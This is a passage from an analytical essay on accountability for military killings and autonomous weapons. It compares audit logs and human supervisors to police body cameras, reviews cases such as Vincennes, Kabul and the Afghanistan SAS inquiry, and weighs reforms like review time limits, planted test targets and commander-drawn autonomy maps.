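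Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth refused that month to release the unedited video publicly, saying it was top secret. By then the Pentagon had published clips from many of its more than 20 boat strikes. The longer video may contain real secrets, such as how well the sensors work at a given distance. But the published clips came from similar aircraft filming similar boats, so it is hard to see why only the minutes in which the survivors died would need to be secret. Congress responded by withholding part of Hegseth's travel budget until its defence committees received the unedited videos. That gave an outside body some power to demand the record, but the public still had only the differing descriptions from Himes and Cotton.

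In April 2024 Israeli drones killed seven workers from the food charity World Central Kitchen in a convoy in Gaza, among them James Henderson, a former Royal Marine. A Royal Air Force plane had flown over Gaza earlier that day, officially to look for hostages held by Hamas. Henderson's father, Neil, told Declassified UK, a news site critical of British foreign policy, that the British defence ministry had refused to show the family the plane's footage. He cannot see how releasing it could affect British security, and hopes it would prove that the Israelis were watching the convoy (Declassified UK's *‘Release Gaza footage,’ British victim demands in new spy flight documentary* (2025)).

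The footage may not show what he hopes, since the plane was there before the strike and may have filmed somewhere else. Britain did not carry out the attack, so the ministry is not obviously protecting its own forces from blame. It may want to hide how its sensors work or what it shares with Israel. Still, Henderson's family cannot find out whether the ministry's reason is a good one. A judge could watch the footage in private and tell them whether it bears on Henderson's death.

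The Israeli military had its own video of the attack. Within four days it dismissed two officers and reprimanded three more, including the general in charge of its Southern Command. This was faster and reached higher in the chain of command than anything done in the Kabul case. The attack had killed citizens of Britain, Australia, Poland, Canada and the United States, whose governments demanded an explanation.

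An independent British inquiry is examining claims that SAS soldiers unlawfully killed Afghans during night raids between 2010 and 2013. Its investigators have found 10,000 photographs from the raids, but Overton (2026) reports in *Most SAS soldiers refused to answer questions over alleged unlawful killings in Afghanistan* that most of the personnel they approached would not answer questions. Some may have sound legal advice not to incriminate themselves. Without explanations from the personnel, investigators may be unable to tell whether a photograph of a dead man beside a rifle shows the result of a gunfight or a planted weapon.

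Overton's *Military police investigator accuses senior officers of obstructing SAS murder inquiry* (2026) reports an investigator's allegation that senior officers kept key evidence from being examined years earlier. If that is right, the military had the records, but its own senior officers kept them from the military police who wanted to see them.

### Why some recordings led to charges

The table sets out the features that might explain the different outcomes.

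| Case | How clear was the record? | Apparent intent | How outsiders got it | Who was under scrutiny | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air, 1988 | Very clear data | Mistake | Official report | Captain and crew | No punishment; payment to families |
| Uruzgan, 2010 | Clear speech, ambiguous images | Mistake | Information request | Drone crew and officers | Reprimands |
| Kabul, 2021 | Blurry and silent | Mistake | Lawsuit | Operators and commanders | No punishment |
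| Blackman, 2011 | Clear, with sound | Deliberate killing | Police found it | Sergeant | Murder conviction, later manslaughter |
| Schulz, 2012 | Clear, partly inaudible | Disputed in court | Broadcaster | Trooper | Murder charge, trial pending |
| Boat strike, 2025 | Disputed by those who saw it | Deliberate strike, legality disputed | Edited clip; private viewing for Congress | Admiral and defence secretary | No charges by the end of 2025 |
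| Henderson, 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Refused | Israeli officers | Dismissals after Israel's own inquiry |

Clear footage does not seem to be enough to hold anyone accountable. The Vincennes tapes recorded the airliner's height and speed more precisely than any helmet camera could, and nobody lost even a promotion because of them. The tapes proved what the aircraft did, but a criminal court would have needed proof of what the captain believed, which radar and transponder data could not provide. The best evidence of his belief was the crew's statements, which helped him because crew members said they had told him that the aircraft was descending.

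Recorded evidence of intent explains the outcomes better. In both cases that led to murder charges, the camera was close enough to record a soldier speaking and then shooting a man on the ground. In the three mistaken attacks, people believed they were firing at an enemy, and honest mistakes about a target are generally not war crimes. A log from an autonomous weapon will mostly resemble the Vincennes tapes. It may record exactly what the sensors detected and when the operator pressed a button, but it will rarely contain anything like Blackman's remark unless it also records what the operators said to each other.

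Intent cannot be the whole explanation, because investigators first cleared Schulz over the same killing for which police later charged him. The law stayed the same, but the video became public in between. Other things had also changed by 2023. An official report in November 2020 had alleged that 25 Australian personnel were involved in serious crimes in Afghanistan, and the government had set up a special investigator's office to pursue such crimes. But that office has had little success in other cases. In February 2026, according to OSI's *Opening statement* (2026), it had 13 active investigations and had stopped actively investigating 39 others. Its work had led to charges against only one person, Schulz, and the video of that killing had already been shown on television.

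Two months later, police charged a second man, Ben Roberts-Smith, Australia's most famous soldier, with five counts of murder. O'Brien explains that investigators in these cases cannot visit the scenes or examine the bodies, so they depend on witnesses and on reports written at the time. Police can therefore charge someone without a recording. A recording seems to help most where the only living witnesses are the suspect's friends.

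Who gets hold of the recording also matters. Blackman's video reached civilian police and Schulz's reached journalists, whereas the military kept the Kabul footage until it had decided that nobody had broken the law. Leaks don't guarantee that the people filmed will be prosecuted. In 2010 WikiLeaks published a cockpit video, with sound, of an American helicopter crew killing about a dozen people in Baghdad in 2007, including two Reuters employees. The Army had already found that the crew followed the rules, and it did not change that finding. A court martial sentenced Chelsea Manning, the soldier who leaked the video along with hundreds of thousands of documents, to 35 years in prison. Manning served about seven.

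The effect of rank is harder to separate from other factors. The men charged over filmed killings were a sergeant and a trooper, while the captain of the Vincennes got a medal. Favouritism may explain some of this difference, but helmet cameras also seldom film senior officers, who usually contribute to a wrongful killing through orders, staffing and deadlines that no camera records. In Uruzgan and after the convoy strike in Gaza, senior people were reprimanded but not criminally charged. O'Brien notes that Australian prosecutors have not charged anyone under command responsibility, partly because of the unusual wording of Australia's law. Roberts-Smith is accused of ordering some of the killings himself.

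### The recordings nobody has seen

These cases are famous because a recording became public or because people fought over one, so they are a poor guide to how often recordings lead to punishment. Suppose an army has video of 1,000 unlawful killings. Ten of the videos become public, two of those lead to a murder charge, and none of the other videos do. Someone who studies only the public cases will conclude that one recording in five leads to a charge, when the true figure is one in 500.

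The bias could also run the other way. If an army reviews its own video and quietly grounds a careless pilot, it has held him to account to some degree, but no newspaper will report it. Nor will newspapers report it when a recording clears a soldier of a false accusation, or when someone decides not to fire because a camera is running. Seven cases are too few to show how common any of this is, and most come from the United States and Britain, which have freedom of information laws and a fairly free press. Russian and Ukrainian drone units have recorded far more killings than all these cases contain, and much of what they publish is propaganda.

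The cases are better evidence of what can go wrong after a recording exists. An army can misread its own footage, as in Kabul, publish only the convenient part, as with the boat, or accept the suspects' account while a video that contradicts it sits on someone's hard drive. To learn how often these things happen, someone outside the armed forces would have to draw a random sample from their archives and find out who watched each recording and what they did.

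## How far does the body-camera comparison hold for autonomous weapons?

Supporters of autonomous weapons can argue that a machine, like a police body camera, leaves a record that makes wrongdoing easier to prove. Critics can answer that a human supervisor, like a body camera, may reassure the public while changing little.

### Weapons that record everything

The supporters' version has a clear author. Müller (2016), in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, cites police officers who film themselves as evidence that recording prevents crimes. His reasoning has four steps:

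1. Courts often cannot convict anyone of a war crime because they lack reliable information about what happened.
2. An autonomous weapon can store complete data on what it did and on the instructions people gave it before the mission.
3. Investigators who have these data can more often work out who was responsible.
4. People who know that a machine is recording events are less likely to kill wrongfully.

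Müller, a philosopher, concludes that autonomous weapons would narrow the responsibility gap.

He is right that missing information protects some criminals. It would probably have protected the marine Alexander Blackman if there had been no helmet-camera video. But many wrongful killings are honest mistakes, and better data usually help the person who made the mistake.

Müller accepts that sometimes nobody is to blame. In his example, a river has not been deeper than five metres in 200 years, and then an eight-metre flood destroys a bridge and kills people. If the engineers took due care, the deaths are an accident, and we don't stop building bridges because of them. A good record would help distinguish such accidents from cases where somebody was careless. But with a weapon, the carelessness may have occurred in a test laboratory two years before the attack, and the weapon's own data would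 not cover that.

The evidence that recording prevents crimes is weaker. Müller writes that police who must film themselves are "much less likely to commit crimes", but he gives no source. The police trials measured uses of force and complaints, not crimes. The largest, in Washington, found no significant effect on either.

It is also less clear whom the recording would deter. A police body camera records the actions of the officer who decides whether to hit someone. A recording cannot deter a drone, so it would have to deter the commander who chose the target area and the engineer who ignored a bad test. The weapon's data may contain only one line about their decisions, or nothing at all.

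Ronald Arkin (2015), a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argued that robots working alongside soldiers could independently and objectively monitor the conduct of "all parties" and report any violations they observed. He repeated the idea in *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how* (2020), calling it a "potential capability". But he supports a moratorium on autonomous weapons until research shows that they reduce civilian deaths, and would at first limit them to narrow missions such as countering snipers.

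An unarmed drone could do this monitoring just as well. Arkin's point is therefore a good reason to put more cameras on the battlefield, but it does little to justify arming the machines that carry them. The monitoring's independence also depends on people in the army that owns the robot, who decide what counts as a violation and which officer receives the report.

### A drone at My Lai

Probasco and Jang (2025), in *Military AI*, imagine such a machine at My Lai, the Vietnamese village where American soldiers killed between 175 and 500 people on 16 March 1968. Hugh Thompson, an Army helicopter pilot, saw the massacre from the air and landed several times to help the villagers. Before going to fetch some of them from a bunker, he told his crew to shoot the American soldiers if they fired on him or the villagers. Probasco and Jang point out that in a future war there may be a drone overhead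 instead of a pilot.

Probasco and Jang's hypothetical "Thompson drone" could have more or less power over the soldiers. If it only provided surveillance, it would be a tool. If it warned the lieutenant in charge that the people in front of him were civilians, it would be a coach, and he could ignore it. He would find the warning harder to ignore if the drone recorded his refusal and reported it to higher headquarters. If it threatened to shoot, it would be an enforcer. They say such a drone is not possible today, and they do not argue for giving machines this authority. They want military leaders to think about how it would affect soldiers' own judgement.

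The drone that reports to headquarters is most like a body camera, but My Lai gives little reason to expect much from it. Thompson told his superiors about the killings the same day. The Army's first inquiry still concluded that about 20 civilians had died by accident, and the public did not learn the truth until November 1969. The photographs that shocked people came from an army photographer's personal camera. He had handed in the film from his official camera and kept the film from his own.

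Headquarters would have found a drone's video harder to dismiss than a pilot's report. But the video would have gone to the officers who failed to act on Thompson's report, and they could have classified it. A drone that persuaded the soldiers to stop, as Thompson did in places, would have been worth having even if nobody watched its recording.

### A person as reassurance

The critics' version draws on research about government software. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms, such as programs that advise judges on whom to release before trial. His argument can be set out like this:

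1. People distrust a system because it makes mistakes, or because it cannot take account of individual circumstances.
2. Officials respond by requiring a person to oversee its decisions.
3. Overseers cannot reliably correct the system's mistakes.
4. The requirement reassures people anyway, so governments adopt systems that might otherwise have met more resistance.
5. When a system does harm, the leaders who adopted it can blame the overseer.

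Green's evidence on how well overseers perform resembles the experiments on military targeting. London police using live facial recognition believed the computer's matches about three times as often as the matches were correct. Judges in several American jurisdictions did overrule their software, but often to detain people it had recommended for release.

A wrongful arrest in Detroit shows how blame can shift. Police arrested a Black man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief also blamed the officers, calling their investigation "sloppy", and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. But the chief himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers deserved criticism for relying on it, but the chief had more power over whether the department used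 it.

Green also finds a contradiction in how a court justified human oversight. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. It upheld one man's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that the program can improve sentences only by influencing them, so there is no reason to use it if judges may do so only when it makes no difference.

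Armies face a similar problem when they say that software makes targeting much faster and that analysts still check every target independently. Both claims can be true if the software saves time by finding candidates, since analysts can then check each one as thoroughly as before. The claims are much harder to reconcile if most of the time saved comes from shorter checks.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. It traces the term "loop" to remote-controlled machines, in which sensors send information to a controller and the controller sends instructions back. Someone who approves a computer's decisions may have no such connection to what happens next. The criticism applies more to an analyst who approves a list of buildings than to an operator with live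 video and a working abort button, who is part of a control loop.

Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence there is for it. They cite a review of more than a hundred studies that found people and AI working together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the AI did not outperform the person, and worse than the AI alone when it did. This doesn't mean that removing the person would always help, because in some of those studies the person outperformed the AI.

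A person who supervises an autonomous weapon can have almost no effect on the outcome. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) gives the example of someone who actively authorises the weapon's choices but has no information of their own. It concludes that this arrangement would seem to comply with a rule requiring a human in the loop, although the person's share of responsibility for the outcome would be insignificant.

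Rules can also give organisations a reason to add a human supervisor in name only. Some European data protection rights apply only when a decision is based "solely" on automated processing, as Wilson and colleagues note, so an organisation may avoid them by adding a reviewer. The American directive on autonomous weapons creates a similar incentive, because a weapon can be exempt from the Pentagon's senior review if an operator selects its targets.

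Defence officials do use the promise of human supervision to reassure people. *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (Providence, 2024) describes many events at which a Pentagon official told a worried audience that policy would always keep a human in the loop, but that has never been the policy.

The effect of the reassurance is less certain. Green supports that part of his argument with examples, and the Wisconsin court might have allowed COMPAS without any talk of judges' discretion. A supervisor who misses most mistakes still prevents some wrongful attacks. Whether the promise of supervision does more harm than good depends on what would have happened without it. If the government would have abandoned a dangerous weapon, the promise may lead to more deaths. If it would have used the same weapon with nobody watching, a supervisor can only help, unless the promise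 also leads commanders to use the weapon more often or in riskier places.

### Preventing harm and recording it

Green writes about people who check software, as do Wilson and colleagues, and comparing those people to body cameras extends their argument. The comparison holds for the politics, because both measures let officials respond to a scandal without saying who will be punished if something goes wrong. A police chief can announce that every officer will wear a camera, and a defence minister can announce that a human will supervise every drone.

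But a supervisor has a different job from a camera. A camera only has to record what an officer does, and it can do that even if everyone ignores it. A supervisor is supposed to stop the attack, and can only do that by paying attention at the right moment. People may die if the supervisor fails, whereas a camera failure deprives investigators of evidence. A supervisor can also take the blame, as the Detroit detective did, while nobody would accept a police chief blaming the camera. The weapon's audit log is the closer equivalent of a body camera.

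The comparison works better between an officer who decides when to record and a commander who decides how a weapon will operate. Seacrest and Snider recommend clear rules for the officer's choice. A commander who can choose whether to keep a human in the loop, on the loop or out of it has even more power, because that choice affects whether anyone can stop a wrongful attack and often how much evidence remains afterward.

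Commanders often have a better excuse for forgoing supervision than police officers have for leaving a camera off during an arrest, which usually breaks a rule. Radio jamming can make supervision impossible, and War on the Rocks, a defence website, describes an American research programme, CODE, in which groups of drones rely more on their autonomous features as interference gets worse. A commander who selects the autonomous mode may be following the rules, so an investigator would have to ask whether the attack was urgent enough to go ahead without supervision. A log of who selected the mode, when, and how bad the jamming was could help.

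### Who holds the evidence

Police departments and armies both hold most of the evidence about their own conduct, but armies can usually keep it secret for longer. An arrested person's lawyer can ask a local judge for the body-camera footage, and a bystander may have filmed the arrest too. After an airstrike, the government that carried it out can classify the recording, and the survivors may live in another country.

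Ashley Deeks, an American law professor, argues in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* that AI makes this secrecy worse. National security decisions are already a "black box" to outsiders, because officials classify them, congressional oversight committees have few staff and limited expertise, and courts largely defer to the government. Many AI systems are also black boxes, because even their programmers usually cannot tell how they reached a recommendation. When officials use such a system in secret, outsiders cannot see the decision and the officials cannot fully explain it. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) similarly asks how a democracy can govern "inherently opaque algorithms employed in an inherently secretive environment".

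Deeks thinks secrecy encourages sloppiness and groupthink, so that even officials acting in good faith make mistakes that an outsider would have noticed.

In the cases so far, secrecy seems to have been a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of understanding AI. The false label on the school in Minab was an old database entry, which anyone could understand without knowing how a neural network works. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, and an AI that could explain itself perfectly would not change that.

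Armies do not always hold the only record of an operation. Deeks notes that technology companies and foreign allies know things about military AI that the public does not. A company that runs targeting software on its own servers might have logs of how people used it, and an ally that took part in an operation might have its own video. But both have reasons to stay silent, and independent researchers often have to rely on what companies choose to disclose. An analysis published by the ICRC (2023) found that much of the available information about the capabilities of loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find something to attack, then crash into it) came from a few sources, often with links to the manufacturers.

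### What an audit log can capture

In the earlier hypothetical case, a drone mistook a farm lorry's irrigation pipes for a rocket launcher, and a sergeant let the attack go ahead. A good log would contain the camera images, the drone's position, the label "launcher" with a confidence score of, say, 91%, the time the image reached her screen, and every button she pressed. It could also record that the major had given her four drones to watch.

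*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends something similar for AI agents in general. Developers should record what an agent received, what it did, what happened as a result, and its reasoning, including any plans it rejected. The aim is to let authorised people reconstruct the agent's actions.

Investigators also need to know that nobody has edited the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that builds on a hash chain. For each entry, software computes a short code, or hash, from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If a major later changed the recorded time of a warning he received, that entry's hash would no longer match, and neither would any hash after it. He could try to recompute the whole chain, so the system also stores evidence of the original on a blockchain, a shared public record that he does not control.

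The system encrypts the log entries and can disclose them one at a time. An army could therefore show a judge the record of one attack without revealing its other missions, which weakens the argument that it must keep the whole log secret.

But Agent Flight Recorder states that it does not guarantee that every event reaches the recorder. A perfect hash chain can protect an incomplete log, just as a police department can safely store every video it has even if its officers did not record the worst incidents. If the sergeant and the major discussed the lorry over a separate radio, the log could be authentic and still omit the most important conversation.

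A log is better at showing that someone did not think carefully than at showing that they did. Suppose an analyst approved 300 targets in a shift, spent an average of four seconds on each, and never opened a second image. Investigators could be fairly sure that she had not checked them properly. If she instead spent three minutes on one target and opened four images, she might have been weighing the evidence or talking to a colleague. Eye-tracking equipment could record where she looked, but not what she concluded.

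The software's choice is difficult to explain for a different reason. A neural network labels an image by passing it through millions of calculations, and investigators may not be able to tell from the logged result which features of the image produced it. The confidence score may not be a reliable probability either. If the developers tested the software in a desert, 91 out of 100 objects with that score might have been launchers, but on farmland, where many lorries carry pipes, the number might be only 40.

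Investigators can learn more if the log includes the original image and the exact version of the software. If the software labelled a lorry carrying pipes as a "launcher", they could edit the pipes out of the image and run the software on it again. If the label changed to "lorry", the pipes probably caused the mistake. This would help explain one attack, and it might show that a simple test on farmland would have exposed the problem. It would not reveal every other object that could fool the software.

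Even a complete log needs somebody to use it. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) says of AI systems in general that logging can support oversight but does not by itself satisfy the duty to oversee them.

### Do one-way drones lose their records?

Many autonomous drones are meant to explode on impact, and nobody expects to get them back, as the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Loitering Munitions* (2017) explains. The part of the log stored on board will often be lost with the drone. The drone could send a copy by radio during the flight, but jamming may prevent that. In the Ukrainian test near Bakhmut, there was no link at all. The drones' maker said that "you cannot see the video, nothing", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

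Some records survive because the unit that launches a drone can keep its own. These could include the search area, the types of target, the software version, the name of the person who chose the mode, and any video that arrived before the signal dropped. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that once jamming has cut off a drone, only the decisions made before launch remain relevant to liability.

The launch records may be enough to judge whether a launch was reckless. If the unit sent a drone to hunt for vehicles on a road full of refugees, investigators don't need to know what its sensors detected on the way down. But suppose the area seemed empty and the drone killed a farmer. The software might have mistaken his tractor for a tank, or it might have correctly identified a tank and the drone missed. The records would not distinguish a software fault from an accident in flight, so the unit might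 not know what to fix.

Data on a drone can survive its explosion, as happened with the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. According to Meduza, Ukrainian officials said that its computer was not encrypted, so experts could view the terrain images it used to navigate and examine code showing which targets it had learned to recognise. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, also reports that the object-recognition code was readable. Other drones in the attack failed to explode and stayed largely intact.

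The experts recovered mostly the drone's instructions. Meduza's account does not mention a recording of the drone's flight, which might have shown whether it ever identified the propane tanks.

The case also reverses the usual problem with body cameras, because the evidence ended up with the country that had been attacked. That happened only because the Russians had not encrypted the computer. Any army has good reason to encrypt its drones, or make them erase their data, so that the enemy cannot copy the software. If Russia does so, investigators will learn much less from future wrecks.

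Müller's claim that machines will keep complete records is therefore most plausible for equipment that stays on a ship or in a headquarters, such as the Phalanx gun or the Maven targeting software, and least plausible for a cheap drone flying alone through jamming. In the drone's case, there is also no supervisor to ask about what happened.

### From a recording to consequences

Suppose 1,000 attacks wrongly kill civilians. A recording can lead to consequences only if the system makes it, somebody keeps it, somebody reviews it, an independent body judges the case, and the authorities act on the judgement. The table gives an invented probability for each step, assuming the case has passed all the earlier ones.

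| Step | Probability | Attacks remaining out of 1,000 | Final number if this step never failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 0.9 | 900 | 24 |
| Kept | 0.8 | 720 | 27 |
| Reviewed | 0.3 | 216 | 72 |
| Judged independently | 0.5 | 108 | 43 |
| Acted on | 0.2 | 22 | 108 |

Multiplying the five probabilities gives 0.0216, so the authorities act on about 22 attacks, or 2%, even though 90% of the attacks are recorded and no single step looks hopeless.

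Perfect recording would raise the total only from 22 to 24, because recording rarely fails in this example. Doubling either the probability of review, from 0.3 to 0.6, or the probability of action, from 0.2 to 0.4, would raise it to 43. An army that already records nearly everything would therefore gain little accountability from better recorders, although it may find buying them easier than letting outsiders judge its officers.

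Reviewing more cases could help less in practice, because changing one step can affect the others. If the army had been reviewing the clearest cases first, the additional ones would be harder to prove. If the probability of action fell from 0.2 to 0.12 as review doubled, the total would rise only to 26.

The weak point also depends on the weapon. For one-way drones under jamming, the probability that the recording survives might be 0.1 instead of 0.8, and the authorities would then act on only about three attacks in 1,000. If those recordings survived as often as the others, the authorities would act on eight times as many attacks. An army that uses many such drones would have good reason to improve its recorders first.

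Counting only the cases that end in action may also be too strict, since Bovens's definition requires only that consequences be possible. If everyone involved in the 108 independently judged cases had to answer questions and could have faced consequences, they were all held to account, but those cases still cover only about one attack in nine.

The most important thing the comparison with cameras leaves out is prevention, because the table starts after people have died. A supervisor who stopped 300 of the 1,000 attacks would save more lives than a better recorder could, unless the fear of punishment made commanders much more careful. With the probabilities in the table, the authorities would act on about 15 of the remaining 700 attacks, leaving about 685 neither prevented nor punished.

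## Which changes would make supervision and accountability real?

Most proposals for reform would fix only one weak point. Giving a sergeant more time to look at a farm lorry carrying pipes may stop her mistaking it for a rocket launcher, but it does nothing for the driver's family if she still makes that mistake. A fund could pay the family, but it would not help her identify the lorry correctly. Little of the evidence for these reforms comes from armies that have tried them, and much of it comes from experiments, past accidents and other dangerous jobs.

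### More time and fewer targets

In its April 2026 report *Hands on the Trigger*, the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon makes a lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule if a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must react immediately would be exempt.

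The rule is meant to prevent attacks from unfolding so fast that the supervisor can only watch. ARI cites research, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, to argue that people need about three seconds to grasp even the basics of a situation and keep learning more until about seven. But ARI also states in the same report that an operator with ten seconds or less cannot process a recommendation and override it. By that standard, five seconds is far too short. ARI concedes that five seconds is a bare minimum and that operators also need training and a clear display.

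The sergeant had 15 seconds, three times the proposed minimum. ARI thinks the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had less than ten seconds, but the British inquiry put it at about a minute. If the inquiry is right, the crew had about 12 times the proposed minimum and still killed two airmen, because they had almost nothing to check the software against.

Perhaps more usefully, the rule would also require a commander to justify removing the human, because an attack without a pause would need an exemption or a waiver. The pause would be a small military disadvantage for a drone with a good video link. But it is useless for a jammed drone, and armies want autonomy largely for missions where drones are jammed, so waivers could become routine.

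For planned strikes, a limit on the number of targets per reviewer would probably help more. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for the speed and scale of military AI to stay within users' cognitive capacities, though it gives no number. At ten minutes per target, one person can review 48 in an eight-hour shift. The limit would work best if reviewers also had to consult a second source. For a building with an old file, that could be a recent satellite image, and checking one would probably have saved the school in Minab.

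Such a limit requires more staff and can delay a surprise attack. Human Rights Watch argues that an army that chooses a faster method of attack cannot use lack of time to excuse skipping precautions. The argument is persuasive for planned strikes on buildings but less so for strikes on a rocket launcher that is about to fire, because the enemy sets that deadline. A headquarters could evade the limit by counting a whole compound as one target or switching to weapons that need no reviewer.

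### Planted false targets

Airports test their baggage screeners by adding images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real luggage. The software then shows the screener whether they caught the fake. An army could similarly add target files it knows to be wrong, such as a clinic labelled as a command post, to a reviewer's queue, and block any approval of those files before it reached an aircrew.

Showing reviewers mistakes more often might keep them alert, but it could also produce more false alarms, as it did in Jeremy Wolfe's baggage-screening experiments. In war, a false alarm could mean rejecting a valid strike on a launcher that later hits a town.

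Planted targets would also show what share of mistakes reviewers miss, a figure no army seems to have published. If a reviewer rejects six of 20 planted targets, the best estimate of the catch rate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 54%. If a unit rejects 60 of 200, the range narrows to between 24% and 37%. Planting one target for every 50 real ones would add only 2% to the reviewers' work. A commander who had read that the unit missed 70% of planted mistakes could hardly tell an inquiry that human review had seemed a reliable safeguard.

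The main difficulty is that an army can plant only the kinds of mistake it has thought of. The Minab file looked convincing because the building had once been part of a military compound. Anyone who had thought to test for that error might have corrected the database instead. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the test files. A fake ambulance in live video could distract an operator from a real one, so those tests should be run in a simulator.

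### Protection for people who refuse

Soldiers already have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, but most doubts about a target fall far short of showing that a strike is clearly unlawful. The sergeant might think only that the tubes look too thin to hold rockets. A useful rule would let any reviewer put a planned strike on hold and have someone outside the chain of command examine it within, say, an hour. Superiors could not punish a reviewer for a hold made in good faith. If a senior officer overrode the hold, that officer's name and reasons would go into the log.

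A promise of protection can make people more candid, as civil aviation shows. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report safety problems, including their own mistakes, to a confidential system run by NASA. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days, and many people have used the system. But reporting a mistake afterwards takes less courage than stopping a strike that a general has ordered.

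Holds would suit buildings better than moving targets, which may be gone in an hour. Some refusals would be wrong, and an army must be able to reassign a reviewer whose judgement is consistently poor. That makes retaliation hard to prove, because a superior can punish a reviewer with night shifts or a lukewarm evaluation and call it ordinary management. The record of overrides may therefore help more than a promise to protect reviewers. If officials did bypass warnings about Minab, as CNN's sources said, such a record would show who did so and why.

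### Letting commanders decide in advance

Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, argues in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) that the war in Ukraine has left the requirement for a person to approve every attack "effectively dead". West Point's Lieber Institute published the guest post without endorsing it. Jamming cuts the links to many drones, and operators of the rest face more attacks than they can properly review. Carey would instead hold commanders responsible for decisions they can make in advance and without rushing.

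The first decision is which program the weapon will run. The program sets the types of target the weapon may attack, its rules and its degree of autonomy. Commanders of Aegis warships already choose among preset modes instead of approving every interception.

The second is a map on which the commander divides the battlefield into cells and gives each one a risk level, a maximum degree of autonomy and an expiry time. Each weapon has a certified rating for what it can do reliably. In a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, a drone with a suitable rating could choose its own targets from an approved class. In a cell with a hospital, only a drone with a higher rating could do so, and any other would need direct human control.

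The drone carries the map, so it can change modes without a radio link. It needs only a clock and inertial navigation, which estimates position from the drone's own movements and becomes less accurate during the flight. If the drone's position might be wrong by 300 metres, it has to treat the hospital's cell as starting 300 metres before its mapped boundary. Carey would not certify a drone for autonomous attacks in a cell if the drone's possible position error was too large for that cell. Once the map expired, the drone would revert to its most restrictive mode until someone loaded a new one.

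Militaries already use "kill boxes" and no-fire areas, so the idea would be fairly easy to adopt. It would also let drones keep fighting under jamming, which often blocks live approval.

Keeping the map accurate is much harder. Suppose a commander clears 40 cells for six hours after a surveillance flight finds no civilians, and each cell has a 1% chance per hour of a civilian entering it. Any one cell has a 94% chance of staying free of civilians for the full six hours, but there is a 91% chance that a civilian enters at least one of the 40. With one-hour windows and a new survey before each, that chance falls to 33% per window, but the army has to fly six surveys instead of one.

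Carey acknowledges that keeping the map right is "the real work". He expects software to become better than people at classifying cells and would welcome software-drafted maps, as long as people make the final decision. But a tired commander who approves such a map is in much the same position as an analyst who approves software-chosen targets, and one mistake could expose everyone in the cell.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to military robots in general. It starts from mission command, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and within what limits, and leaves them to work out how. A machine would likewise act within the commander's intent. Accountability would rest on controls across the whole unit instead of on one person's ability to override the machine.

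Their only worked example is a fictional robot vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to ask before taking any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle's message fails to get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

That makes sense for an ambulance, because waiting for permission could kill the patient, but it would be dangerous for an armed drone, because later disapproval can't undo a killing. Carey's drones become more restricted when their permission expires, which is the right default for a weapon. Sharing accountability across a unit is also risky, because everyone may then blame someone else.

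Wood (2025) argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that weapons may sometimes operate fully autonomously, and that people can keep control and responsibility if they use such systems to extend their own will. His argument is plausible for a torpedo among enemy warships, because the captain knows roughly what it will do and wants it done, but much less plausible for a drone above a town, where the commander cannot foresee whom it will encounter.

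Early decisions would make it much easier to establish who decided what, though they may not close the responsibility gap completely. An investigator could find out who cleared a cell, when, on what evidence, and whether the weapon's rating was justified. A commander who ignored a report of refugees on the road could be relieved of command.

Criminal guilt would often be harder to prove when a commander approves an attack area in advance. An analyst who approves a strike on a house has at least had the chance to look at it, but a commander who approved attacks in a field at six in the morning never saw the farmer who walked into it at ten. Because a prosecutor would usually have to prove more than carelessness, early decisions narrow the accountability gap only if armies treat careless mapping of attack areas as a serious disciplinary offence. Otherwise, the records will show who approved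 the area, but nobody will face consequences.

### Testing and certification before purchase

ARI also wants Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. Suppliers would have to show that a system meets standards for reliability, human oversight, explainability and privacy. Each system would come with a "model card", a document listing its training data, test conditions, known failures and the uses it is not certified for.

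Model cards address a failure that no operator can fix. ARI gives the example of Maven, whose image-recognition software was trained mainly on data from American operations in Afghanistan. When the US military tried to use it to track refugees in Ukraine after the Russian invasion, it was of little use until people added images from Ukraine. In the lorry case, the procurement official would have learned from a model card that the software confused pipes with launch tubes, and he could not later have claimed that nobody warned him.

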